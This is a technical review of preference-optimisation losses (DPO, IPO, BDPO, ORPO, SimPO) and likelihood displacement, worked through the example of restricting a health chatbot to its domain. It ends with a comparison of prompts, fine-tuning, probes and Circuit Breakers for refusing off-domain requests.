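*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how far the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall. In its experiment, GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 passes over 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of chat preferences. The table gives average log-probabilities.

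| Passes through the data | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A thousand passes are far more than anyone would use in practice, but the preferred responses had already lost 33 points after a hundred.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) also tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses. They trained Qwen 0.5B, a small open model, for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a collection of general preference pairs. Under DPO, both responses became less likely, and their combined probability gradually declined. They concluded that probability moved to out-of-distribution responses, including irrelevant ones.

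The decline proves that other texts gained probability, but it doesn't show which ones or whether the model changed subject. They could include good paraphrases of the preferred response, although the paper argues that similar responses probably declined too. In one sample from the paper, a model trained with an added SFT term, one of the remedies described below, responded to a simple equation with a string of wrong fractions, which was bad text but still mathematics.

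### Evidence of a move to forbidden answers

Razin and colleagues did identify the responses that rose in probability. In their simplest experiment, a model had to output one token to indicate whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred token, then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, for three of the combinations they tried.

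| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, much of the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It compares its internal state, a list of numbers representing the text so far, with a similar list, or vector, for each token. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector.

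Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The direction of training is (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2), and the subtraction cancels most of what "No" and "Never" share. A step in this direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 5 and raises the score of "Yes" by 4. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", they become about 0.24, 0.0002 and 0.76. Training on this pair has made "No" much more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but the model now usually says "Yes".

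In the experiment closest to domain restriction, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Both models already refused most of these requests. For each request, the researchers sampled two responses from the model and preferred a refusal to an answer. If both were refusals or both were answers, a reward model chose between them. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

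After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The lost probability went to the answers that training was meant to prevent. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade between safety and usefulness.

Pairs with two responses of the same kind caused much of the damage. To find such pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, giving totals H⁺ for the preferred response and H⁻ for the dispreferred one. Their similarity score is

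H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In tests on general preference data, sets of pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred responses' probability, while a simple measure of shared wording didn't predict the falls. On the unsafe requests, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rates dropped again.

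For a health chatbot, the basic template, which contrasts a refusal with an answer, carries relatively little risk of this problem. Pairs that prefer a polite redirection to a blunt refusal are riskier, as are pairs of two similar health answers.

The fixed refusal template may itself increase displacement, though, because domain training deliberately makes it the preferred response to out-of-domain prompts and the dispreferred response to in-domain ones. The analysis by Razin and colleagues predicts more displacement when the same response is preferred for one prompt and dispreferred for another. The effect is probably strongest for near-misses, which are out-of-domain prompts that the model represents similarly to in-domain ones. Varying the refusals might reduce the effect, but the model would still have to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

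### Changing the loss

Several remedies add a penalty or a limit to DPO. The table applies them to the tax example, with β = 0.1 and the settings explained below. Training minimizes the loss, so a remedy discourages an outcome if the loss is higher for that outcome than at the start. In the last column, the refusal falls from −20 to −22 and the tax answer from −15 to −22.

| Method | Loss at start | Refusal −24, tax answer −35 | Refusal −22, tax answer −22 |
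| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.69 | 24.18 | 22.47 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| IPO | 25 | 121 | 0 |
| BDPO | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

**An added SFT term** rewards the preferred response directly:

loss = DPO loss − α × ln P(y⁺ | x)

The table uses α = 1. In the first outcome, the DPO part of the loss falls by 0.51 while the refusal's log-probability falls by 4, so α must be above about 0.13 to discourage that outcome. Cho and colleagues likewise found that values of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's behaviour unchanged in their example, while 10 distorted it badly.

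At α = 1, however, SFT dominates. With β = 0.1, DPO starts by pushing the preferred response up with a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for the SFT term. DPO's weight then shrinks as the pair becomes easy, while the SFT weight stays the same. The model may therefore memorise the preferred responses, and a health chatbot would copy any weaknesses in its training answers. In the unsafe-request experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but removing similar pairs raised refusal rates more. (ORPO includes an SFT term from the start.)

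**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only if the preferred response falls below its reference probability:

loss = −ln σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) − λ × max(0, −r̂(x, y⁺)))

With λ = 5, the penalty in the first outcome is 5 × 0.4 = 2, which outweighs the reward difference of 1.6. But a larger fall in the tax answer's log-probability can offset the penalty. If it drops to −60, the loss is only 0.12, even though the refusal is still at −24. In a toy experiment by Cho and colleagues, DPO-Positive kept the preferred response's probability from falling but hardly raised it. On Qwen 0.5B, the preferred responses did become more likely.

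**IPO**, short for Identity Preference Optimization, is the remedy that Azar and colleagues proposed for near-certain preferences. It replaces the unlimited reward with the probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss sets a fixed target for the change in the log ratio:

loss = (ln [P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x)] − ln [P₀(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)] − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the change in the log ratio is 5. The first outcome changes it by 16, so IPO penalises it for overshooting. β therefore limits how far training moves the model from the reference, even when the labels are unanimous. If the reference model gives two possible responses equal probability, IPO's optimum chooses the preferred one 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1, while DPO's optimum chooses it every time.

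IPO's fixed target may be too small for domain training. The tax answer starts out about 148 times as likely as the refusal. A target of 5 only makes them equally likely. At β = 0.2 the target is 2.5, and the tax answer is still 12 times as likely when the loss reaches zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows more generally that IPO can reach zero loss with the pair still in the wrong order if the reference model favours the dispreferred response by a log ratio of more than 1/(2β).

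IPO doesn't prevent displacement either. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, it controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, not how far either moves from the reference model. In the last column of the table, the loss is zero even though the refusal has become less likely. Azar and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in an appendix. If the pairs leave out a response that the model can give, infinitely many models minimise the loss, and these models differ in how likely they are to give that response. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with both DPO and IPO.

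**BDPO**, or Bounded DPO, limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the dispreferred response. Cho and colleagues replace P(y⁻ | x) in the DPO loss with a mixture:

λ × P(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) × P₀(y⁻ | x)

With λ = 0.5, this can never fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the tax answer's log-probability to −35 reduces the loss barely more than lowering it to −22. Reducing the loss further requires raising the refusal's probability. Cho and colleagues proved that the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability if there is only one pair and every training step reduces the loss. Under those conditions, the refusal's log-probability here could not fall below about −20.7. Neither condition is realistic when training on thousands of pairs, so the proof does not guarantee this bound for a deployed chatbot.

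The limit also weakens the push against unwanted answers. Once the tax answer is a hundredth as likely as before, training directly pushes down its log-probability about a fiftieth as strongly as it did at the start, other things being equal. The model may still favour the refusal, but BDPO does less than DPO to drive the probability of a known forbidden answer towards zero.

Cho and colleagues compared these methods, apart from IPO, on Qwen2.5 models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The last column gives the KL divergence from the starting model after the 100-pass experiment.

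| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B | KL divergence, 0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 | 372 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 | 240 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 | 177 |

BDPO did best in every column and took no longer to train than DPO, but the score differences are small and come from one run per configuration. The KL figures show more clearly that an SFT term can correct the direction of training and still leave the model far from where it started.

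### Newer losses

Pipano and colleagues proposed SquaredPO, which divides β by the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability. The implicit reward therefore changes much faster as a response becomes less likely. If the refusal's log-probability stays at −20, lowering the tax answer's by 3 brings the SquaredPO loss to about 0.002 at β = 0.1. DPO would need a fall of about 60. SquaredPO therefore does little to lower the probability further, which probably helps limit side effects. But a fall of 3 leaves the tax answer about 5% as likely as before, which may not be enough of a reduction to keep a model in its domain.

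In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with either DPO or SquaredPO to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with the original model's. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8% after one pass through the data to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's stayed at about 51%, barely an improvement on the original model. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO reduced displacement but didn't eliminate it.

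*ACPO* (2026) constrains the preferred and dispreferred responses differently in models that process images and text, so that training acts mostly on the dispreferred response. The preferred response's reward stayed fairly steady, whereas under DPO it rose briefly and then declined. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

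### Sampling new pairs from the current model

A trainer can also keep the same loss and collect new pairs as the model changes. If training on one tax answer shifts probability to another, the next round of samples will probably contain the new answer, and the trainer can mark it as dispreferred. A fixed data set doesn't allow this, but collecting new pairs means generating and labelling responses again each round.

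Sampling from the model is not enough by itself, since Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs from the model before training and the refusal rate still fell sharply. A domain trainer should probably also discard pairs of two refusals or two tax answers, and repeat the sampling during training. The choice of samples affects the result even when the labels are correct. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and how the pairs were sampled.

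None of these papers tested its remedy on domain restriction. The closest task is refusing unsafe requests, where Razin and colleagues compared only an SFT term, filtered pairs and a separate set of human-labelled responses, which also avoided displacement. A trainer adapting any of these methods to a health chatbot would need to track the log-probabilities of refusals and health answers separately, since an average over both could hide a fall in one. Sampling responses to held-out tax questions would show whether any lost probability had moved to other refusals, gibberish or tax advice.

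## Odds-ratio training without a reference model

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, and trainers usually run a round of SFT first. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) needs neither the copy nor the separate round. It adds a penalty for the dispreferred response directly to the SFT loss. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed the method in *ORPO* after observing a side effect of SFT.

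### How SFT can promote the wrong response

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. The dispreferred responses also became more likely, and some ended up more likely than the preferred ones. SFT rewards the model for the tokens of the preferred response but does not specifically penalize any alternative. Both responses in a pair are chat replies to the same message, so learning to write one also helps the model write the other.

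A refusal and a tax answer have less in common, so SFT on refusals probably doesn't teach a model to give tax advice. The in-domain half of the data is more likely to cause trouble, because SFT on health answers trains the model to answer directly and in detail, and it could then answer tax questions the same way. Pairs that contrast two topics, such as the two answers to the headache question, are closest to the HH-RLHF experiment.

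### The loss

ORPO works with the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response. For a response of N tokens, this is the geometric mean

p = P(y | x)^(1/N)

The odds of the response are p / (1 − p). Writing p⁺ and odds⁺ for the preferred response, and p⁻ and odds⁻ for the dispreferred one, the loss is

loss = −ln p⁺ − λ × ln σ(ln [odds⁺ / odds⁻])

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that shrinks as the odds ratio grows.

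Suppose the refusal of a tax question has p⁺ = 0.4 and the tax answer has p⁻ = 0.2. The odds are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is 2.67. The sigmoid of its logarithm is 2.67 / 3.67 = 0.727, and the penalty is −ln 0.727, or about 0.32. The SFT term is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The total loss is 0.95 with λ = 0.1 and 1.23 with λ = 1.

### Odds compared with probabilities

In this example, the plain probability ratio is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, not far from the odds ratio. The two ratios are almost the same when both probabilities are low, and differ most when the preferred response is already likely. If p⁺ is 0.9, bringing the penalty down to 0.05 requires a ratio of about 19.5. To reach that ratio, p⁻ has to fall to 0.32 with odds, but to 0.05 with plain probabilities.

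The odds ratio therefore requires less suppression of the dispreferred response than the probability ratio does. Hong and colleagues argue that this matters when preference training is combined with SFT, because the model has not yet adapted to the data and strong suppression could make its output degenerate. In their UltraFeedback test, the probability ratio quickly pushed the average log-probability of dispreferred responses below −4, a probability of under 2% per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

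Gentler suppression protects the model's general fluency, but it leaves known tax answers more likely than a harsher loss would.

### Why the loss averages over tokens

Without a reference model, a loss based on total log-probabilities would often score a short refusal above a longer answer before any training. Suppose a ten-token refusal has a probability of 0.05 per token and a 200-token tax answer has 0.6 per token. Their total log-probabilities are about −30 and −102, so the refusal scores higher, although the model would almost never give it. DPO avoids this problem because both implicit rewards start at zero, whatever the lengths. ORPO avoids it by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, which correctly ranks the refusal far below the tax answer.

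Averaging over tokens can also make a stock refusal look more likely than it is. Whether a model refuses depends largely on its first few tokens, and the rest of a memorised refusal follows almost automatically. Suppose the model starts the refusal with probability 0.01 and gives each of the nine remaining tokens 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.63. If it starts the tax answer with probability 0.9 and gives each of the other 199 tokens 0.6, the geometric mean is 0.60. The refusal scores higher, even though the model produces it only about 1% of the time.

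The loss still trains the model toward refusing. The penalty is about 0.64, and most of the SFT term comes from the refusal's unlikely first token. But that token has a weight of one tenth in the refusal's average, while the tax answer's first token has a weight of only one two-hundredth in its own. The loss helps mainly by making the refusal more likely to start. A trainer who watches the odds ratio could easily conclude that the model has learned to refuse when it has not.

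### What happens when a refusal is almost certain

The gradient of the log odds follows from writing them as ln p − ln(1 − p). The second part changes by p / (1 − p) times as much as ln p, so

∇ ln odds = ∇ ln p × [1 + p / (1 − p)] = ∇ ln p / (1 − p)

The gradient of the penalty, before multiplying by λ, is then

−s × [∇ ln p⁺ / (1 − p⁺) − ∇ ln p⁻ / (1 − p⁻)], where s = odds⁻ / (odds⁺ + odds⁻)

Hong and colleagues print this formula without its leading minus sign. Dividing by 1 − p also amplifies updates when a response is likely, not when it is unlikely as they write, because the divisor is close to 0 for a nearly certain response and close to 1 for an unlikely one.

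A fixed refusal is easy to memorise, so its p⁺ can approach 1, where the odds and 1 / (1 − p⁺) both grow steeply. The sigmoid factor s shrinks at the same rate, which keeps the update bounded. The table shows this for a tax answer whose p⁻ stays at 0.2. The last two columns give the factors that multiply ∇ ln p⁺ and ∇ ln p⁻.

| Refusal's p⁺ | Refusal's odds | s | Upward push on refusal | Downward push on tax answer |
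| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.027 | 0.27 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0031 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.00031 |

The upward push levels off at 0.25, the odds of the tax answer. Its effect on the weights still fades, because ∇ ln p⁺ shrinks as the probabilities of the refusal's tokens approach 1. The downward push almost disappears, so once the model has memorised the refusal for a given prompt, ORPO does little more to lower the probability of the tax answer.

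DPO, by contrast, keeps suppressing the tax answer at this point. A refusal that starts with a log-probability of −20 can gain at most 20, which at β = 0.1 is an implicit reward of 2, so any further reduction in the loss has to come from making the tax answer less likely. DPO therefore suppresses the answers in the training pairs more thoroughly, but it is also more likely to cause side effects.

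### What λ controls

When p⁺ = 0.4, p⁻ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the SFT term raises the probability of the refusal with a weight of 1, and the penalty adds 0.045 to that weight. The penalty also lowers the probability of the tax answer with a weight of 0.034. Training at this setting is therefore mostly SFT, and raising λ to 1 makes the penalty ten times stronger.

λ also determines whether ORPO tolerates likelihood displacement. In the earlier DPO example, the refusal's log-probability fell from −20 to −24 and the tax answer's from −15 to −35. If both responses have ten tokens, this change raises ORPO's SFT term from 2.0 to 2.4 and lowers the penalty from 1.04 to 0.27. The total loss rises if λ is below about 0.52, so training resists the change. Above that value the loss falls, and ORPO rewards displacement as DPO does.

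An experiment by Hong and colleagues with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback shows a similar pattern:

- At λ = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely, but the dispreferred ones did not become less likely.
- At λ = 0.5, the preferred responses rose and the dispreferred ones fell.
- At λ = 1, both fell, and the gap between them widened.

The turning point depends on the model and data. With OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, training with λ = 1 made dispreferred responses less likely, while preferred responses stayed about as likely as under SFT.

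On MT-Bench, a set of graded conversations, the Mistral model did worse with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.1 in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better in the humanities and role-play. Hong and colleagues suspect that a large λ fits the model too closely to the preferred responses in the training data. In a health chatbot, exact answers about doses matter more than lively prose, so its trainer has some reason to start with a low λ and raise it only if the model still answers off-topic questions, such as those about tax.

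### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, describe another method without a reference model. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and the preferred response has to win by a margin γ:

loss = −ln σ(β ln p⁺ − β ln p⁻ − γ)

With β = 2, γ = 1 and the same probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the reward difference is 2 × ln 2 = 1.39. Subtracting the margin leaves 0.39, and the loss is about 0.52. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SimPO as DPO with a constant in place of the reference model, plus the margin and the averaging.

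SimPO has no SFT term. Its loss is the same whether the two responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.04 and 0.02, so both can become less likely without increasing the loss. Meng and colleagues found that larger margins lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. As the margin grew, answer quality improved and then got worse.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) puts ORPO and SimPO in one class and DPO in another. ORPO and SimPO are similar when per-token probabilities are low, because odds and probabilities are then nearly equal. But the tokens of a memorised refusal have probabilities close to 1, where odds and probabilities differ greatly. ORPO also has an SFT term, which SimPO lacks. A domain trainer therefore shouldn't treat the two methods as interchangeable.

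### Training without an anchor

DPO uses a reference model to keep the trained model near its starting point. ORPO has no reference model, and its SFT term instead keeps the model near the preferred responses in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists SFT plus the odds term as ORPO's regularisers and the target margin as SimPO's, none of which depends on the original model.

Without a reference model, the quality of the training answers matters more for the health chatbot. If they are shorter or less accurate than what the model already wrote, ORPO pulls the model towards them. The loss does not protect abilities that the training data leaves out, such as answering health questions in a language missing from the data. Developers can only limit the damage indirectly, by using a low learning rate, few passes through the data and a broad set of in-domain answers.

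Meng and colleagues report that SimPO stayed reasonably close to the original model in practice. They attribute this to a small learning rate, preference data covering many subjects and tasks, and language models' tendency to keep what they know. Such varied data is harder to get in domain training, where half of the preferred responses may be the same sentence. They also warn that, without a reference model, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates, though they did not see this with proper tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

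The deployer also loses the implicit reward as a tool for inspecting the finished model. ORPO leaves only the odds, which are high for any text the model predicts well, including fluent tax advice. The trainer could save the starting model and compute the log ratio, but ORPO's loss does not train that ratio to reflect preferences. The implicit reward was already a doubtful detector, so its absence matters less.

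### Savings in memory and time

For each pair, DPO runs both the trained model and the reference model on both responses, which takes four forward passes. ORPO needs two. Its training step is still less than twice as fast, because both methods have to compute gradients for the trained model, which is a large part of the work. In a test by Meng and colleagues on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, SimPO, which saves the same passes, took about 20% less time and 10% less memory per processor than an ordinary implementation of DPO.

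Omitting the reference model saves more memory for larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, which is the size of a second copy at one or two bytes per weight.

However, DPO doesn't strictly need that second copy. As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, a trainer can run the reference model separately from preference training and store its log-probabilities. With LoRA, the trainer can recover the reference model by switching off the added weights. ORPO's more lasting advantage is having one training stage to set up and tune instead of two. After training, ORPO and DPO models take the same amount of compute to run.

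In *D-CoT*, Ubukata (2026) used ORPO with LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on a single consumer graphics card, choosing ORPO partly because it needs no reference model. The training data were 5,079 pairs meant to teach orderly reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 55.7% to 64.7%. Ubukata reports no scores for models trained on the same data with SFT or DPO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from ORPO's loss.

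### Results on chat, summaries and mathematics

The first comparisons favoured ORPO. Hong and colleagues used a reward model to compare responses from small OPT models trained either with ORPO or with SFT followed by DPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the ORPO model's response scored higher.

| Model size | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million weights | 41.7 | 48.8 |
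| 350 million weights | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 70.9 | 57.8 |

ORPO's advantage over DPO grew with model size, but the DPO baseline may have been weak. Hong and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and trained for up to three passes with DPO but up to ten with ORPO. In a separate test, they could not evaluate the output of their Llama-2 7B model trained with DPO, which suggests a problem with the settings. They also found that ORPO gave less varied responses to the same request. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the average similarity between five responses was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO. A deployer who also uses VALID would gain less from drawing new responses if the model keeps writing nearly the same answer.

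Later comparisons mostly use AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The benchmark corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Meng and colleagues tested four starting models. On all four, ORPO scored between 0.4 and 11.8 percentage points below DPO, and SimPO scored highest.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) explain much of this disagreement in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They first separated ORPO's two terms. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in four ways and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests.

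| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ORPO loss in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO's odds term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO performed about as well as DPO only when training began with SFT and then used the odds-ratio term alone. Training in a single stage, ORPO's main convenience, lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by about nine points. Omitting the reference model seems to have done little or no harm. Meng and colleagues had started ORPO from an SFT model but kept the SFT term in the loss. That combination scored lowest in the table, at 13.4%, close to the 12.2% they reported for a similar Llama model.

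Gorbatovski and colleagues then added a separate coefficient, β, that multiplies the log odds ratio in ORPO's odds term, and searched over β and the learning rate for every method. Some software uses the name "beta" for λ, so anyone training a model should check whether a setting changes β or λ. The table gives the average and standard deviation of AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B across each method's three best settings.

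| Method | Best setting (%) | Average of best three (%) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 26.82 | 26.16 | 0.73 |
| IPO | 28.18 | 27.07 | 1.00 |
| SimPO | 27.65 | 26.99 | 0.65 |
| ORPO, odds term after SFT | 28.25 | 25.67 | 2.28 |

With careful tuning, the four methods score nearly the same. ORPO has the highest single score but the lowest average, so it appears more sensitive to its settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that methods with a reference model were generally more stable across settings, although their best results were no better. Someone who can do only one or two training runs may care more about stability than about the best possible score.

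The differences were similarly small on other tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, a judge preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary 91.2% of the time for DPO, 90.2% for ORPO and 91.6% for SimPO. On six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-14B, DPO and ORPO both averaged 32.8%, and SimPO averaged 31.5%.

The gap was larger between methods that compare the two responses and methods that score each response separately. The four methods in the table all compare responses, and their best scores on Llama 3.1 8B were 27% to 28%, while four methods that score responses separately reached 21% to 23%. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to wasted capacity, because separate scoring keeps pushing responses up or down even when their order is already right. The gap disappeared on the summaries and was small for a model with three billion weights.

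All the methods reached at least 95% of their full score with about a tenth of the SFT data, but with only 1% to 5% of it, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 examples, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO and SimPO. Domain data sets are often this small, so the reference model may be more useful for them than the main results suggest, although these experiments still used the full set of preference pairs.

### Why chat scores don't settle the choice for a domain

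None of these comparisons tests whether a model stays in a domain. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) includes both ORPO and DPO, but it studies how well preference training carries over to a new domain, not whether the model declines requests outside its own domain.

The chat benchmarks can even reward the wrong behaviour. AlpacaEval 2 contains general instructions, and its judge picks the better of two answers. A health chatbot that correctly declined almost all of those instructions would lose nearly every comparison.

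The best settings may not transfer either. DPO did best on Llama 3.1 8B with β = 0.003, far below the 0.1 that Hong and colleagues used. For a 300-token response, 0.003 times the total log-probability is about 0.9 times the per-token average, which is close to SimPO's best β of 1. For a ten-token refusal, it is 0.03 times the average. A β tuned on long chat answers would give changes in a short refusal very little weight in DPO's loss, while ORPO and SimPO would still give them full weight.

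## What experiments show about trained refusal, classifiers and prompts

Chat benchmarks don't show whether a trained model keeps to its domain. Yunis and colleagues at IBM Research tested this directly by comparing six methods on the same tasks. They posted their results in October 2024 and published a revision in March 2026.

### Tasks and models

Yunis and colleagues defined domains by type of task rather than by subject. They took most of their prompts from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection in which each task has instructions and examples. They grouped these prompts into eight categories: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, story composition, dialogue generation, question answering and program execution (computing the result of a described function). They added school mathematics problems from GSM8K and general requests, such as requests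 for recipes, from Alpaca.

In each experiment, some categories formed the target domain and others supplied the off-domain training prompts. The remaining categories tested the model on unseen kinds of request, with 256 prompts per category. The models were versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and IBM's Granite 7B that could already follow instructions. Most of the detailed experiments used only Mistral.

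### The six methods

The simplest method was a system prompt that told the model to answer only requests related to the allowed tasks and to give the fixed refusal to everything else. The other methods used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their results measure each method combined with the prompt.

For SFT, Yunis and colleagues trained the model to give the dataset's answers to allowed requests and the refusal to all others. For DPO, they used the basic pair template, with the original model as the reference rather than a model already trained with SFT.

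The fourth method was a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states as its input. It works as follows:

1. The unchanged language model processes the request.
2. At each layer, the system averages the model's internal states over all tokens except the first, whose values are unusually large. It then scales the average to length 1, so that no layer dominates.
3. It joins the averages from all layers into one long list of numbers.
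4. A small neural network classifies this list as allowed or off-domain.
5. If the request is allowed, the language model answers it.

The probe is the closest thing to a filter in the experiment, because it works outside the model's weights and doesn't change the answers. However, it classifies the request before any response exists, so it can't catch a disguised off-domain request whose topic shows only in the answer. It also has no certificate and needs labelled off-domain prompts, whereas VALID's guide model needs only in-domain text.

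The fifth method, Circuit Breakers, comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, who designed it to interrupt harmful outputs. It trains the model's internal states directly instead of training it to give a refusal. If h₀ is the state before training and h the state during training, the two parts of the loss are

allowed requests: ‖h − h₀‖²

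off-domain requests: max(0, cos(h, h₀))

The first part is the squared distance between the two states, so it keeps the model's processing of allowed requests as it was. The cosine in the second part is 1 if the states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a state starts at (1, 0) and training moves it to (0.6, 0.8). For an allowed request, the loss is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, so training pulls the state back. For an off-domain request, the loss is the cosine, 0.6, which falls to zero if the state moves on to (0, 1).

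A model cannot produce a sensible answer from an internal state at right angles to the original. When Yunis and colleagues asked one of these models for a letter to the writer's younger self, it produced "words TV" over and over. A health service would have to detect such text and replace it with a proper refusal.

The sixth method was SFT followed by Circuit Breakers.

### Tuning and counting refusals

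Yunis and colleagues tuned each training method on one split of the tasks, with sentiment analysis allowed and four other categories off-domain, and then reused the settings. They tried seven learning rates and five training lengths for each method and, for DPO, five values of β between 0.05 and 0.75. The best DPO run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for 512 steps, and the best SFT run used 10⁻⁴ for 256 steps. They don't report which β they chose. Because they tuned it on sentiment analysis, where the labels are very short, it may have suited summaries and stories less well.

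The researchers counted refusals by searching the first 30 characters of each response for nine expressions, including "cannot", "sorry" and "don't". For Circuit Breakers, they also counted repetitive text as a refusal. They adjusted both rules until the results matched human judgments on small samples almost perfectly. The method suits a fixed refusal, but one of the tasks was dialogue generation, where a character's line beginning with "Sorry" would have counted as a refusal.

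### Results with several tasks allowed

In the first of two larger tests, the target domain contained six categories: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, story composition and dialogue generation. The off-domain training prompts came from program execution and school mathematics. Question answering and Alpaca's general requests were the off-domain kinds not seen in training.

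The table gives the results for Mistral 7B. The answer score runs from 0 to 1, and the other columns are percentages. "Declined" covers refusals by the model, rejections by the probe and the broken output from Circuit Breakers. The ± values show how much the results varied, presumably between categories.

| Method | Answer score | Allowed requests declined | Trained off-domain kinds declined | Unseen kinds declined |
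| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | 0.25 ± 0.18 | 10 ± 11 | 70 ± 4 | 42 ± 11 |
| SFT | 0.46 ± 0.24 | 1 ± 2 | 95 ± 3 | 28 ± 16 |
| DPO | 0.21 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 2 | 100 ± 0 | 54 ± 6 |
| Probe | none given | 19 ± 21 | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 13 |
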